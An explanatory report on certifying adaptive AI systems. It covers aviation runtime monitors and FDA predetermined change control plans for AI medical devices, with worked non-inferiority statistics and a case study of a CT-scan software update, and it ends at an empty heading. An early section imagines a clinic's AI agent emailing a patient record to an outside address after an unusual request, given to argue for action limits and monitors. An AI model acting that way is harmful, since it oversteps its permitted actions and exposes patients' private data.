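# Certifying Adaptive AI Systems by Permitted Behaviour Instead of Fixed Configuration

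## What a safety approval covers, and why adaptive systems strain it

A safety approval, or certification, is a judgement that using a particular system in a particular setting will not carry unacceptable risks. Regulators make that judgement before a medical device goes on sale or an aircraft carries passengers, and the approval usually covers one documented version of the product. If the maker changes the product significantly, the regulator reviews it again. This is called fixed-configuration approval, and it suits products that stay the same for years.

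Approving a fixed configuration works less well for an adaptive system, which behaves differently after approval because its maker retrains it, it learns in use, or it chooses its actions while running. Some regulators and engineers have therefore begun to approve an envelope, a stated boundary around the versions or actions that an approval covers in advance. Versions or actions inside the boundary need no new review.

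### One version, tested and frozen

An infusion pump, which meters a drug into a patient's vein, serves here as an example of a medical device. Its US maker typically files a 510(k), a notice showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. The notice describes one design and the tests on it, and FDA clears that design. The maker then manages any alterations through change control. Staff review each alteration, check that the altered pump meets its specification, approve it, and keep records that an FDA inspector can ask to see. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) counts even a patch or a "tweak" as a design change.

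Many changes need nothing more than that. A maker needs a new 510(k) when a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or when it is a major change in intended use, the medical purpose of the device. The maker decides this first, by assessing which risks are new and which existing ones have changed. If a new 510(k) is needed, the maker can't market the changed pump until FDA clears it. A fix that only protects the pump against hackers would normally not need one, as RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported of the 2016 draft. A new formula for computing the dose probably would. FDA also expects a new filing when a maker alters a device to improve clinical outcomes significantly, which is often the reason for retraining a model.

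Aircraft software, such as the software that controls the pumping of fuel between the tanks of an Airbus A340-600, goes through a longer version of the same routine. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not certify such software by itself, only complete aircraft or engines, because many hazards arise from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. Computer scientist John Rushby describes the steps in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). The regulator settles which rules apply, and the manufacturer proposes how to meet them. Safety analysts then work down from the aircraft to its parts, considering what would happen if each function failed. At some level of detail this analysis stops, and engineers write requirements for the component and show that its code meets them. The industry guideline DO-178B lists 66 objectives for software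 whose failure could be catastrophic and 28 for software whose failure would be minor. The objectives include tests derived from the requirements, and records that trace each requirement to its code and tests. When someone later modifies the aircraft, engineers assess the effect on the original safety analysis, and the authorities class the change as minor or major (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, 2016).

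The method has a good record. When Rushby wrote, investigators had attributed no crash in passenger service to a software error. In the incidents he could study, essentially all the software failures came from wrong requirements and none from programming mistakes. The two later Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, also fit this diagnosis. In both, flight-control software acted on readings from a faulty sensor.

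*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) includes among its cases an A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, on which two engines stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks still held plenty. The aircraft had two fuel computers, both with known faults, and the one ranked as healthier controlled the pumps. That computer could not put its commands onto the data bus, so the pumps never received them. The backups stayed idle because the computers did not report that both had failed. The software had not changed since certification and met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong.

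### Retraining, learning in use, and composing actions

Retraining between releases disturbs fixed-configuration approval least. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a neural network that estimates the fuel in an aircraft's tanks from sensor readings. Engineers trained it on data from a detailed simulation and then froze it. They also proved that its output stayed bounded and well behaved between the points they had tested, since a network can fit every test point and still produce erratic output between them. Retraining it on better data would produce another frozen network, which they could check with the same tests and the same kind of proof. Wilkinson and colleagues regard the safety concerns for such systems as similar to those for any other fixed design. However, a maker who wants to release an improved model every few months must go through a review each time or leave the older, worse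 model in service.

A system that keeps learning in use has no finished version for an assessor to examine. An adaptive flight controller, for example, compares the aircraft's actual response with the response a reference model predicts, and adjusts its own control parameters to reduce the difference. It can therefore cope with damage or conditions its designers didn't foresee. But the parameters are real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many settings, and no test campaign can try them all.

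The controller's correct output in a test depends on what it has already learned. Nobody can observe that learned state directly, so a tester may not know what result to expect.

An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, strains approval differently. It usually acts through tool calls, or structured requests to other programs. Suppose a clinic's agent can look up a patient's record, change an appointment and send email. On Monday it looks up a record and moves an appointment. On Tuesday, after a differently worded request, it looks up the same record and emails it to an outside address. The clinic has seen each of these calls before, but not in this sequence. Nobody has changed the code or the model weights, so change control has nothing to review. The number of possible sequences also grows quickly with the number of steps. With 20 distinct calls available,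 a ten-step task has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, about ten trillion, before counting the different text each call might contain.

Ordinary software also receives new inputs every day and produces new outputs, but the requirements for a fuel computer, for example, define the right output for each class of input, and testers can sample from those classes. An agent's user often supplies little more than a goal. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish systems that stop adapting after design from those that keep adapting in operation, and an agent built on a frozen model could seem to belong to the first, easier category. The closest thing to an agent in their report is a planner that revises an aircraft's trajectory in flight. They want monitors to check each of the planner's results against safety and operational limits, with a fallback in case it fails to reach an answer.

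### Boundaries on versions and boundaries on actions

These differences call for two sorts of envelope. A change envelope is the set of future updates to a system that an approval permits without a new review. Fixed-configuration approval covers a single version, v₀, while a change envelope covers a set of versions V that includes v₀. An action envelope is the set of actions A(s) that a running system may take in a given situation s, whatever produced the action, so it is defined without reference to versions.

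A change envelope therefore gives no protection against the clinic's agent, which is still at v₀, the approved version, when it emails the record. An action envelope could exclude the email if someone had thought to prohibit it and a mechanism outside the model enforced the prohibition. However, an action envelope does not show that a model is still as accurate after an update. A retrained diagnostic model might still produce only permitted outputs, "disease" or "no disease", but be wrong more often.

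A component that learns in use can need both a change envelope and a monitor that enforces it. For an adaptive component that estimates a parameter to improve efficiency, Wilkinson and colleagues propose a safe range for the value, which serves as the change envelope. If the estimate leaves this range in flight, a monitor on the aircraft discards it and substitutes a fixed value, such as the midpoint. Even this simple scheme needs an argument that the substitution is safe, because a sudden jump from the last estimate to the midpoint could itself upset the aircraft.

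Three established approaches serve different purposes. The FDA's predetermined change control plan (PCCP) restricts updates by listing future changes and how the maker will test and release each one. Runtime assurance restricts actions by having a trusted monitor watch an untrusted component and hand control to a trusted fallback before the system crosses a safety limit. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that either kind of restriction is adequate for a stated use.

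### Moving part of certification to runtime

In aviation, *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) called for new approaches, arguing that certification by standards was very expensive, doubtful when manufacturers outsourced development, and a barrier to innovation. *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?* (Rushby, 2008) placed adaptive systems at the far end of a trend it called "delayed binding". Manufacturers were already reusing components, assembling separately built software and configuring it when it loaded. Each practice postponed the point at which the final software existed, but certification still depended on an assessor being able to examine all of it well before use. Rushby argued that because adaptive systems leave part of the design until runtime, part of the assurance should also happen then.

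*Runtime Certification* gives the technical version. Rushby wanted certification to rest on an explicit case instead of compliance with a standard, and he wrote the core of that case as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Engineers argue that, given assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the design S satisfies the requirement R. Once they have written the assumptions down, software can check many of them, but not all, during operation and raise an alarm when one fails. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched up and down because its air data unit had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, while the restart procedure assumed at most one. Systems often cannot detect a faulty component, so Rushby also proposed monitoring for behaviour that departs from what engineers recorded in testing, and monitoring safety properties of the whole system. He thought it mostly pointless to monitor low-level requirements,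 because certified software rarely breaks them even when the aircraft is in trouble, as the A340 incident showed.

He also noted that a monitor can guarantee that something bad does not happen, but not that something good eventually will, unless the good thing has a deadline. For example, it can check that "the pumps run at least once an hour" but not that "the pumps move fuel". An intervention can also be worse than the fault. In May 1997 the display system of an American Airlines Airbus A300 registered a roll rate above 40 degrees per second, which its designers had considered implausible, and reset itself. The roll was real, and the pilots lost their displays while they were trying to recover the aircraft. The mechanism worked as designed, but the designers had set the threshold too low and chosen a dangerous response.

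Besides the monitors, Rushby asked for two changes in how assessors work. He wanted them to analyse whether the implementation preserves safety, instead of establishing that it matches its requirements exactly, as DO-178B had them do. He also wanted them to be willing to examine the models behind automated verification tools and then trust those tools to build monitors, or even controllers, that run in flight. His examples included automated planners, whose plans a checker could inspect before they were carried out. He meant runtime checks to supplement, not replace, assurance before deployment, chiefly for emergencies outside the design conditions.

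Eight years later, Wilkinson and colleagues at Honeywell and NASA examined the problem for one type of system in FAA report TC-16/4, which carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. The system was a flight controller that learns during flight but applies the learned values only on a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure. They advised starting with a safety case and deriving requirements for the whole system from it before turning to the software. Those requirements should state when adaptation may start, what range each learned parameter may take, and how the system detects and recovers from a breach. They also recommended that certification give more weight to mathematical proof and simulation and less to testing. They believed this approach would fit the existing regulatory framework without major change.

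The proposal depends on two techniques that Wilkinson and colleagues said did not yet exist: a way to sort the infinitely many learned states into a manageable number of classes, and a way to measure how much of the state space an analysis has covered. They excluded self-modifying software and genetic algorithms because these looked extremely hard to model, and they recommended a trial on a real adaptive system as future work. Control theory can supply stability proofs for the kind of controller they chose, and the permitted ranges can follow from those proofs. For controllers that rewrite their own control parameters directly, they conceded that setting bounds or providing a fallback might be infeasible. Safety would then depend entirely on analysis done before deployment.

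The more recent *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) suggests changing the boundary as evidence builds up. A drone would be certified first for rural areas in daylight, then for towns or for night flying, and its permissions would be narrowed again if performance fell. This allows a regulator to correct a boundary that turns out too wide or too narrow. The regulator must still decide, at every stage, whether the current limits are good enough to stand in for knowledge of what the drone will do within them. Anyone who approves a PCCP or a runtime monitor must likewise decide what has to be true of a boundary before approving it can replace approving what lies inside it.

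## How a predetermined change control plan works

A US maker of medical devices can ask FDA to approve such a boundary by filing a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device, and FDA reviews the two together. The maker can then release the changes listed in the plan without asking FDA again, as long as it follows the plan exactly.

### The law, the guidance and the quality rules

FDA proposed the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019, and in December 2022 Congress added it to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as section 515C. Under this section, changes that would normally require a new submission don't need one if they are consistent with a plan that FDA has authorized. The section covers 510(k) clearance and premarket approval (PMA), the more demanding route for high-risk devices. FDA also authorizes plans through its De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent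 on sale.

In August 2025 FDA issued its current guidance on plans for devices that contain AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Three FDA officials, Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025), had explained the policy that January in a webinar of the same name. Section 515C applies to all devices, not only software, and is optional for makers. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get clearance for a device that falls short of this standard by promising to improve it later.

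The August text replaced an edition that FDA published under the same title in December 2024, and the differences appear to be small. The FDA Group (2025), in the trade newsletter *RA/QA News Roll*, reported only one change, that FDA had removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The 2024 edition had taken its definitions of AI and machine learning from a 2023 executive order and cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe an August text with the same three-part plan, flowchart and six examples.

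The guidance is not binding, so a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law. But once FDA authorizes a plan, the maker is bound by it, because FDA treats the plan as part of the device.

FDA also expects makers to carry out every update under their quality system, the documented procedures by which a company designs, checks and changes its products. Both editions cite the Quality System Regulation for this, but FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) replaced it on 2 February 2026. The new regulation incorporates an international standard, ISO 13485:2016. On the same day, FDA stopped using an inspection technique that had structured its inspections for decades, according to King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection* (2026). The new regulation probably matters little for the plans, because FDA judged the old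 and new requirements substantially similar when taken as a whole. FDA said it would update the guidance's references.

FDA must refuse a plan filed with a PMA if the manufacturer's production methods break the quality rules. It may withhold clearance of a plan filed with a 510(k) if the manufacturer's failure to follow those rules could seriously endanger health.

### The three parts of a plan

One of FDA's six examples is software for intensive care. It reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor, and sounds an alarm when its AI model detects a pattern that marks the start of physiologic instability. The maker wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

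The plan's first part, the Description of Modifications, would list this change and state the performance the maker expects from it. The entry would also give the reason for the change, how often the maker expects to make it, and whether people or software will install it. Plans can generally include three kinds of change:

- better performance from retraining on the same type of signal, as with the monitor
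- new sources of input, such as another manufacturer's scanner, or limited additions such as the patient's age
- use in a particular subgroup of the patients for whom FDA has already authorized the device

FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test, and says this is to keep review efficient. Reviewers must judge every change on the list before the maker has made any of them, and they could not assess a vague entry such as "improve the model."

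The second part, the Modification Protocol, explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It starts with data management, which covers where new data will come from, which patients they will represent, and how staff will keep the test data away from the people developing the model. FDA generally wants test data from several hospitals that did not supply training data, since a model can test well by learning patterns specific to one hospital.

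Someone must also decide when each patient in the test data really became unstable. The maker scores the model against this judgement, which is called the reference standard. FDA asks who makes the judgement, what information they have and how uncertain the result is. If the maker changes its definition of instability for a later update, a sensitivity of 90% no longer means the same thing.

In the protocol's next component, on retraining, the maker states which parts of the software may change. These may be only the model's weights, or also its architecture and input processing. The maker also names what will trigger retraining, such as a set amount of new data or signs of drift, which is a change over time in the device's inputs or performance. For performance evaluation, the protocol sets out the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, which are the results a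 change must reach before release. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the latest modified version, and checks that properties it did not mean to change have not got worse.

Update procedures cover the release itself. FDA asks how the maker will install the software, confirm that critical alarms still work afterwards, tell users what has changed and watch for problems. It also asks whether hospitals can decline an update and whether the maker can restore the previous version. The labeling should describe the version a hospital has, so it shouldn't include a planned improvement until the maker has released it.

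A plan with several changes also needs to show which methods apply to each change. FDA suggests a table with a row for each change and a column for each of the protocol's four components.

The third part is the Impact Assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol address them. The maker must also discuss how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. In another of FDA's examples, the plan for software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes includes support for additional X-ray machines and retraining to raise sensitivity. Each change could work alone, but the retrained model could still do badly on images from a new machine.

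### Testing one update

For the patient monitor, FDA requires the retrained model to have a significantly lower false-alarm rate. It also limits how far sensitivity, the share of real episodes of instability that the software detects, can fall below that of the original device. This limit is called the non-inferiority margin. FDA uses placeholders for the baseline sensitivity (y%) and the margin (z%), but wants specific values in a real plan whenever possible.

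Suppose the original device detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. The maker must then show that the new model's true sensitivity is above 87%. A test reveals only the share of test episodes that the model detected, which may be higher than its true sensitivity by luck, so the maker calculates a lower bound that allows for this. If the model detects a share p̂ of n episodes, the usual approximation for a one-sided 95% lower bound is:

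p̂ − 1.645 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The update passes if the bound is above 87%. A model whose true sensitivity was exactly 87% would pass about one time in 20.

| Episodes detected | Share detected | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 905 of 1,000 | 90.5% | 89.0% | Passes |
| 136 of 150 | 90.7% | 86.8% | Fails |

The model in the second row detected a slightly larger share of episodes but still failed. It may be as good as the original, but 150 episodes are too few to show it. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass a test of that size only about one time in three, and the maker would need about 650 episodes to give it an 80% chance of passing. The choice of formula doesn't affect either result. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives bounds of 88.9% and 86.0%.

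Passing doesn't show that the new model is as good as the old one either. A model that really detects 88% of episodes would pass a 1,000-episode test about one time in four. Setting the margin means making a clinical decision that fewer false alarms are worth some risk of missing more real episodes, up to 30 more in every 1,000 if the margin is 3 points. FDA therefore asks makers which clinical considerations they used to set their criteria.

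These figures treat the 90% baseline as exact, although the maker would have estimated it from an earlier test. If that test had included only 200 episodes, even a score of 905 out of 1,000 would fail, because the uncertainty in both results means the new model could be as much as 3.3 points worse than the original. Running both models on the same recordings usually reduces this uncertainty.

The false-alarm rate needs its own test. Suppose the original device averages 4 false alarms per 100 hours of monitoring, and the new model produces 320 in 10,000 hours, or 3.2 per 100. If the alarms occur independently, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 3.5, which is below 4, so the update passes. In a real ward, a few patients might account for most of the false alarms. The 320 alarms would then provide less independent evidence, and the upper bound would be higher.

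If an update fails in a way the maker can't resolve, the maker must record the failure and not release the change. The maker may test again, however, if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) identifies this as a clarification in the 2024 edition. Retesting is reasonable if, for example, a hospital sent corrupted recordings. But the maker investigates its own failure, and a second attempt makes a wrong pass more likely. A model at exactly 87% has almost a one-in-ten chance of passing at least one of two independent tests.

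### From a passed test to a release

Suppose the model that detected 905 of 1,000 episodes also passed the false-alarm test. The maker then works through FDA's flowchart. It first checks whether the Description of Modifications includes this change, which it does, because the plan lists retraining to reduce false alarms. It then checks whether it followed the data, methods and criteria in the Modification Protocol. If so, it records the change and its analysis in its quality system, updates the labeling, tells users and releases the new version without submitting it to FDA for approval.

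The maker still has to produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted, but keeps it in its own files. FDA has judged the test in advance and normally won't see the result before the new model reaches patients. An inspector can examine the records later. If the maker later files a new submission for the device, it should summarize the changes made under the plan. FDA then wants to understand the device's current performance, but doesn't intend to review again whether each change was adequate.

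If either answer is no, the plan does not cover the change. The maker then applies the ordinary rules for deciding whether a modified device needs a new submission. The device will usually need one, since a plan contains only changes that would otherwise have required a submission.

A change listed in the plan can still fall outside it and require a new submission. In an FDA example, software recommends ventilator settings, and its plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. The maker collects the data and retrains the model, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. FDA would therefore require a new submission, though it does not suggest that the new standard is worse.

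FDA defines a deviation as any case where the maker does not or cannot follow the plan. Missing an acceptance criterion is also a deviation. If the maker releases the device despite a deviation, the device will generally be legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", making it illegal to sell across state lines. FDA can seek a court order or seize the product. A maker can lawfully skip a planned change, or file a new submission for it instead of using the plan.

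Changing the plan itself generally requires another submission. A maker could not widen the monitor's margin from 3 points to 5 on its own, for example, because the wider margin would allow models that FDA had not agreed to. FDA recommends submitting a summary of the revisions and, where practicable, a version with tracked changes. It will focus its review on what has changed most.

For some revisions, a maker can use a Special 510(k), a shorter filing for changes to a company's own device. Baumhardt regrets that FDA does not let makers use it to add a plan for the first time. If FDA and the maker can't resolve problems with a plan during review, FDA may still authorize the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

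### An ability the plan did not cover

In the FDA's second scenario for the patient monitor, the maker retrains the model to improve its sensitivity, but in testing its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same as before. The maker notices that the new model can also predict instability before it begins, and would like to advertise this. The old model could only detect instability as it started.

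FDA would require a new submission to add prediction, which the plan did not list. The plan's methods and statistics could not show whether the predictions were good, because they measure whether the model detects episodes as they start, not how early a prediction comes or how often a predicted episode fails to happen. Nurses and doctors might also respond differently to a warning about the next hour than to an alarm about the present, and FDA had no reason to consider that in the original review.

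The maker in this example noticed the new ability and wanted to make a claim about it, but a retrained model could also change in a way that nobody was looking for. Suppose the new monitor still detected 90% of episodes overall but was worse at detecting them in patients with pacemakers. The overall test would not reveal this decline. FDA tries to reduce this risk by asking makers to check high-risk subgroups and properties they did not intend to change, and to monitor performance after release. These checks find a problem only if someone thought of the subgroup or property, or if enough goes wrong in use for the maker to notice.

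### What has to stay the same

Section 515C requires every change under a plan to keep the device within its intended use. In general FDA also expects the indications for use to stay the same. These are more specific and state, for example, which patients and conditions the device is for. FDA thinks most changes to them would be too difficult to assess in advance. It might accept some, such as naming an additional component that works with the device. In all of FDA's examples, even a successful change can be outside the plan:

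| Device | Change covered by the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within the margin | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software | More phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining with a different reference standard |
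| Ultrasound assistant | Better detection of shoulder abnormalities | A new claim of better performance in some children |
| Feeding-tube software | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |
| Imaging system sold with a drug | Faster detection without loss of accuracy | A new group of patients, or a different dose of the drug |

The maker of the feeding-tube software trained the new function on the same images, and it detected collapsed lungs with the same sensitivity and specificity as the feeding-tube model had on its own task. FDA would still want a new submission. In the ultrasound example, FDA had already authorized the device for a group of patients that included the children. The maker only wanted to say that the device now worked better for some of those patients, but the plan had not listed that change.

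The last restriction applies when another company uses a device with a plan as its predicate, the existing device with which a 510(k) compares a new one. The company must compare its product with the predicate as it was before any changes under the plan. If FDA cleared a monitor with 90% sensitivity and its maker later raised this to 94% under a plan, a competitor would have to show that its device was equivalent to the 90% version.

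This prevents a version that FDA has never examined from becoming the standard for other products. It also allows a competitor to enter the market with a device that is worse than the one hospitals now use. The updated monitor can become a predicate only after FDA clears it in a later submission. Even then, FDA does not intend to reopen the changes made under the plan, so in the later review it checks how the device now performs rather than each step that led to it.

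### Different versions at different hospitals, and automatic updates

The simplest updates are global, meaning every device receives the same one. FDA also allows local updates, which differ between hospitals or even between patients. In the ventilator example, the maker retrains the model for a particular group of patients and installs the new versions only at the relevant sites. The plan must specify which local conditions justify a different version, and the labeling should describe the version installed at each site.

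Local updates can make testing much harder. A company that sells its monitor to 50 hospitals could probably collect 1,000 episodes of instability fairly quickly, but a single hospital might supply only 150. With the margin and baseline used above, a local model that was exactly as good as the original would then fail about two times in three. The company could pool data from similar hospitals, accept a wider margin or wait longer between updates. Pooling gives up some of the evidence that the model suits the hospital it was adapted for, and suiting that hospital was the reason for a local version.

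Updates can also be manual or automatic. In a manual update, someone at the company or hospital helps make, review or install the change. In an automatic update, software implements the change by itself, and at the extreme the device adapts continuously as it receives new data. FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but does not promise to authorize them in general. It will look at the benefits and risks of the particular device, the proposed changes and its own experience with such plans, and it encourages makers to talk to it before filing.

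FDA suggests that makers set boundaries on the range of automatic updates, much like the safe range that Wilkinson and colleagues proposed for learned values in aircraft. FDA does not specify what form the boundaries should take or what should happen when an update reaches one. None of its six examples involves an automatic update. In each, the maker carries out and tests the change, so someone has a chance to notice a suspicious result before release. An automatic system would have to apply the acceptance criteria and reject a bad update itself, or rely on monitoring and a return to the previous version after the harm had begun.

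### A list of changes with a test for each

A PCCP permits a set of versions V, which contains the approved version v₀ and any later version that the maker produces through a listed change, by following the protocol, and that meets the acceptance criteria. Most of these versions don't exist when FDA authorizes the plan, so neither FDA nor the maker can name them. FDA instead approves a procedure for deciding which versions to admit.

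Whether the plan covers a model therefore depends on more than how the model behaves. If a ventilator company trains two models that end up with identical weights, they will recommend the same settings for every patient. But if the company tests one against the reference standard in its protocol and the other against a different standard, it may release only the first without a new submission.

This makes the boundary much narrower than "any version that behaves safely" and much easier to assess. For the patient monitor, FDA has to decide whether a particular test of sensitivity and false alarms is good enough for one kind of retraining, in a device whose purpose stays the same, rather than define safe behaviour for every model a company might train.

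## Pre-approved changes in practice and in other laws

Most makers of AI devices have not obtained a plan of this kind. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, read FDA's public summaries of all 168 AI-enabled devices authorized in 2024 and found plans for 28 (16.7%). Plans were less common among radiology devices (15 of 125, or 12%) than among other devices (13 of 43, or 30%).

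### How many devices have a plan

Other researchers have found lower figures. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) studied the devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, and *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported the results. The consultancy Innolitics counted one year's clearances in its *2025 Year in Review*. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) counted every AI device up to the end of 2024.

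| Count | Period | AI devices | With a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almarie and colleagues | 2024 | 168 | 28 | 16.7% |
| Innolitics | 2025 | 295 | 30 | 10% |
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |
| Carvalho and colleagues | To end of 2024 | 1,016 | 15 | 1.5% |

These counts can't all be right. The counts for 2024 and 2025 add up to 58 plans, but Dabek and colleagues found 43 over a longer period. Carvalho and colleagues found about half as many plans across all years as Almarie and colleagues found in 2024 alone. The researchers may have searched different records or defined "AI device" differently. Even so, in every count at least five out of six devices had no plan.

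None of these figures shows how many updates makers have released under their plans, since makers don't file those updates with FDA.

One reason for the low numbers may be that a submission with a plan takes longer to prepare, which can delay the device's launch, according to *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. Almarie and colleagues found that FDA took a median of 151 days to clear a 510(k) in 2024, so a plan might save about five months of review for each change it covers, but the maker has to design tests in advance for changes it may never make. IMDRF suggests leaving the plan out of the first submission and adding it when the maker first files for a change. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different levels of experience had all gotten plans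 authorized, and concluded that there must be barriers not yet identified.

### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve reads chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish IPF from more than 200 other lung diseases, and when the scans are inconclusive they may resort to a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of death. FDA authorized the software in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that the software's maker, IMVARIA, has since developed under that plan.

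Version 1 analysed only the CT scan, using a convolutional neural network, a type of image model that looks for local patterns. Version 2 keeps this network and adds a vision transformer, which relates every region of the scan to every other. The transformer also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The software combines the two models' outputs, but if any of these patient details is missing, it uses version 1. IMVARIA trained the transformer on the same group of patients as the original network.

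Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study that supported the original authorization. Panels of doctors, who had surgical tissue for 95% of the patients, diagnosed IPF in 83 of them. Like version 1, version 2 had to exceed 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which is the share of patients without IPF whom the software correctly rules out. The plan also set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points for each measure.

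| Patients | Sensitivity, version 1 | Sensitivity, version 2 | Specificity, version 1 | Specificity, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 41.0% | 44.6% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| 137 with thin-slice scans, the type Fibresolve is for | 55.0% | 57.5% | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| 124 of those 137 whose other tests had not confirmed IPF | 53.1% | 56.2% | 85.9% | 87.0% |

Version 2 met the criteria, but the improvement is small. Among all 300 patients, it detected 37 cases of IPF, compared with 34 for version 1, and gave 26 false positives, compared with 29. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and the published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine. The test therefore doesn't establish that version 2 is better, but it supports the weaker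 claim the plan required. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity was −1.2 to +9.1 percentage points, and for specificity it was −0.5 to +3.7.

A margin of 10 points is wide for a device that detects 41% of cases, because a version that lost 10 points would miss about a quarter of the patients whom version 1 finds. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues explain that the plan tied the margin to the lower confidence bound for version 1's performance, which for sensitivity was 31%. But that bound depends on how many IPF patients the original study included, not on how many missed diagnoses doctors would accept. A smaller study would have had a lower bound and so, by the same reasoning, would have justified a wider margin.

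The 30% target gave more protection here. With 83 IPF patients, an update would have to detect about 33 for its sensitivity to be significantly above 30% at the usual 5% level, which is close to the 34 that version 1 had detected. In a much larger test, though, a version with a true sensitivity of 32% could meet both criteria.

Using the same patients for both versions made the comparison more precise. But doctors collected all 300 cases at two US sites between 2005 and 2018, so the result provides little evidence about newer scanners or other hospitals. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do a new independent validation.

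The plan also required IMVARIA to confirm before deployment that version 2 was not inferior in subgroups. The published comparisons cover age, sex, lung function, hospital, scanner manufacturer and slice thickness, and show no clear decline. But Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the comparisons as exploratory and say that several groups were small, so the results can't rule out a decline in any one of them. Among patients whose lung function was still good, each version detected only 11.8% of IPF cases, so the extra information did not help detect early disease, which is hardest to see on a scan.

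The paper lists IMVARIA among its authors' affiliations and names no outside body that judged whether version 2 met the criteria. This is consistent with a PCCP, under which FDA leaves that judgement to the maker.

### What outsiders can check

IMVARIA's partners have published more about this update than most readers will be able to learn about others. For most devices with a plan, the main public source is FDA's summary of the authorization. Dabek and colleagues found that 90% of the 43 plans came with a public list of modifications, 83% with a modification protocol and 72% with an impact assessment. These figures show only that a summary included an element, which could be a sentence or a full set of test criteria.

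According to Carvalho and colleagues, FDA recommends that the summary give the planned changes, the test methods, the performance each change must reach and how users will learn of the changes. But a criterion such as "no more than 3 points worse" is of little use to a hospital that doesn't know how well the original performed. Almarie and colleagues found both sensitivity and specificity in only 49 of the 168 summaries from 2024. These figures overstate the gap in reporting, because some of the other devices do tasks, such as outlining organs on a scan, that need different measures.

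Makers can reply that FDA sees the whole plan and that publishing it would help competitors. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, for example, treat Fibresolve's full architecture and training procedure as proprietary. This reply reasonably answers the worry that nobody competent has examined the plan, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to install an update or whether its own patients resemble those in the test.

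Hospitals may also not notice that the software has changed. About three-quarters of the change plans Dabek and colleagues studied included a public notification plan. Of these, 33% included a notice in the software itself and 30% included writing to users directly. But 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labeling or instructions for use, which a radiologist who has used the device for two years has little reason to reread.

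### Makers judging their own updates

A maker has a financial interest in concluding that its own update passed. However, makers already decide under the ordinary 510(k) rules whether a change needs a new submission, and a plan leaves them less discretion because FDA has agreed to the tests and pass marks beforehand. It is also illegal to release an update that fails those tests.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) draws on a more general defence from the theory of regulation. A regulator that can't prescribe every detail of a company's work may do better to require evidence that an outsider can audit, and then review that evidence instead of repeating the work. The argument is good if the regulator does review the evidence, but an FDA inspection might come long after hospitals have started using a version that should have failed.

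Publishing results also lets outsiders check an update. A reader can use the Fibresolve totals to work out how many patients each version diagnosed correctly and how the maker arrived at its margin. FDA doesn't require makers to publish such results after each update, and a maker has less reason to do so when the results are disappointing.

### Evidence after release

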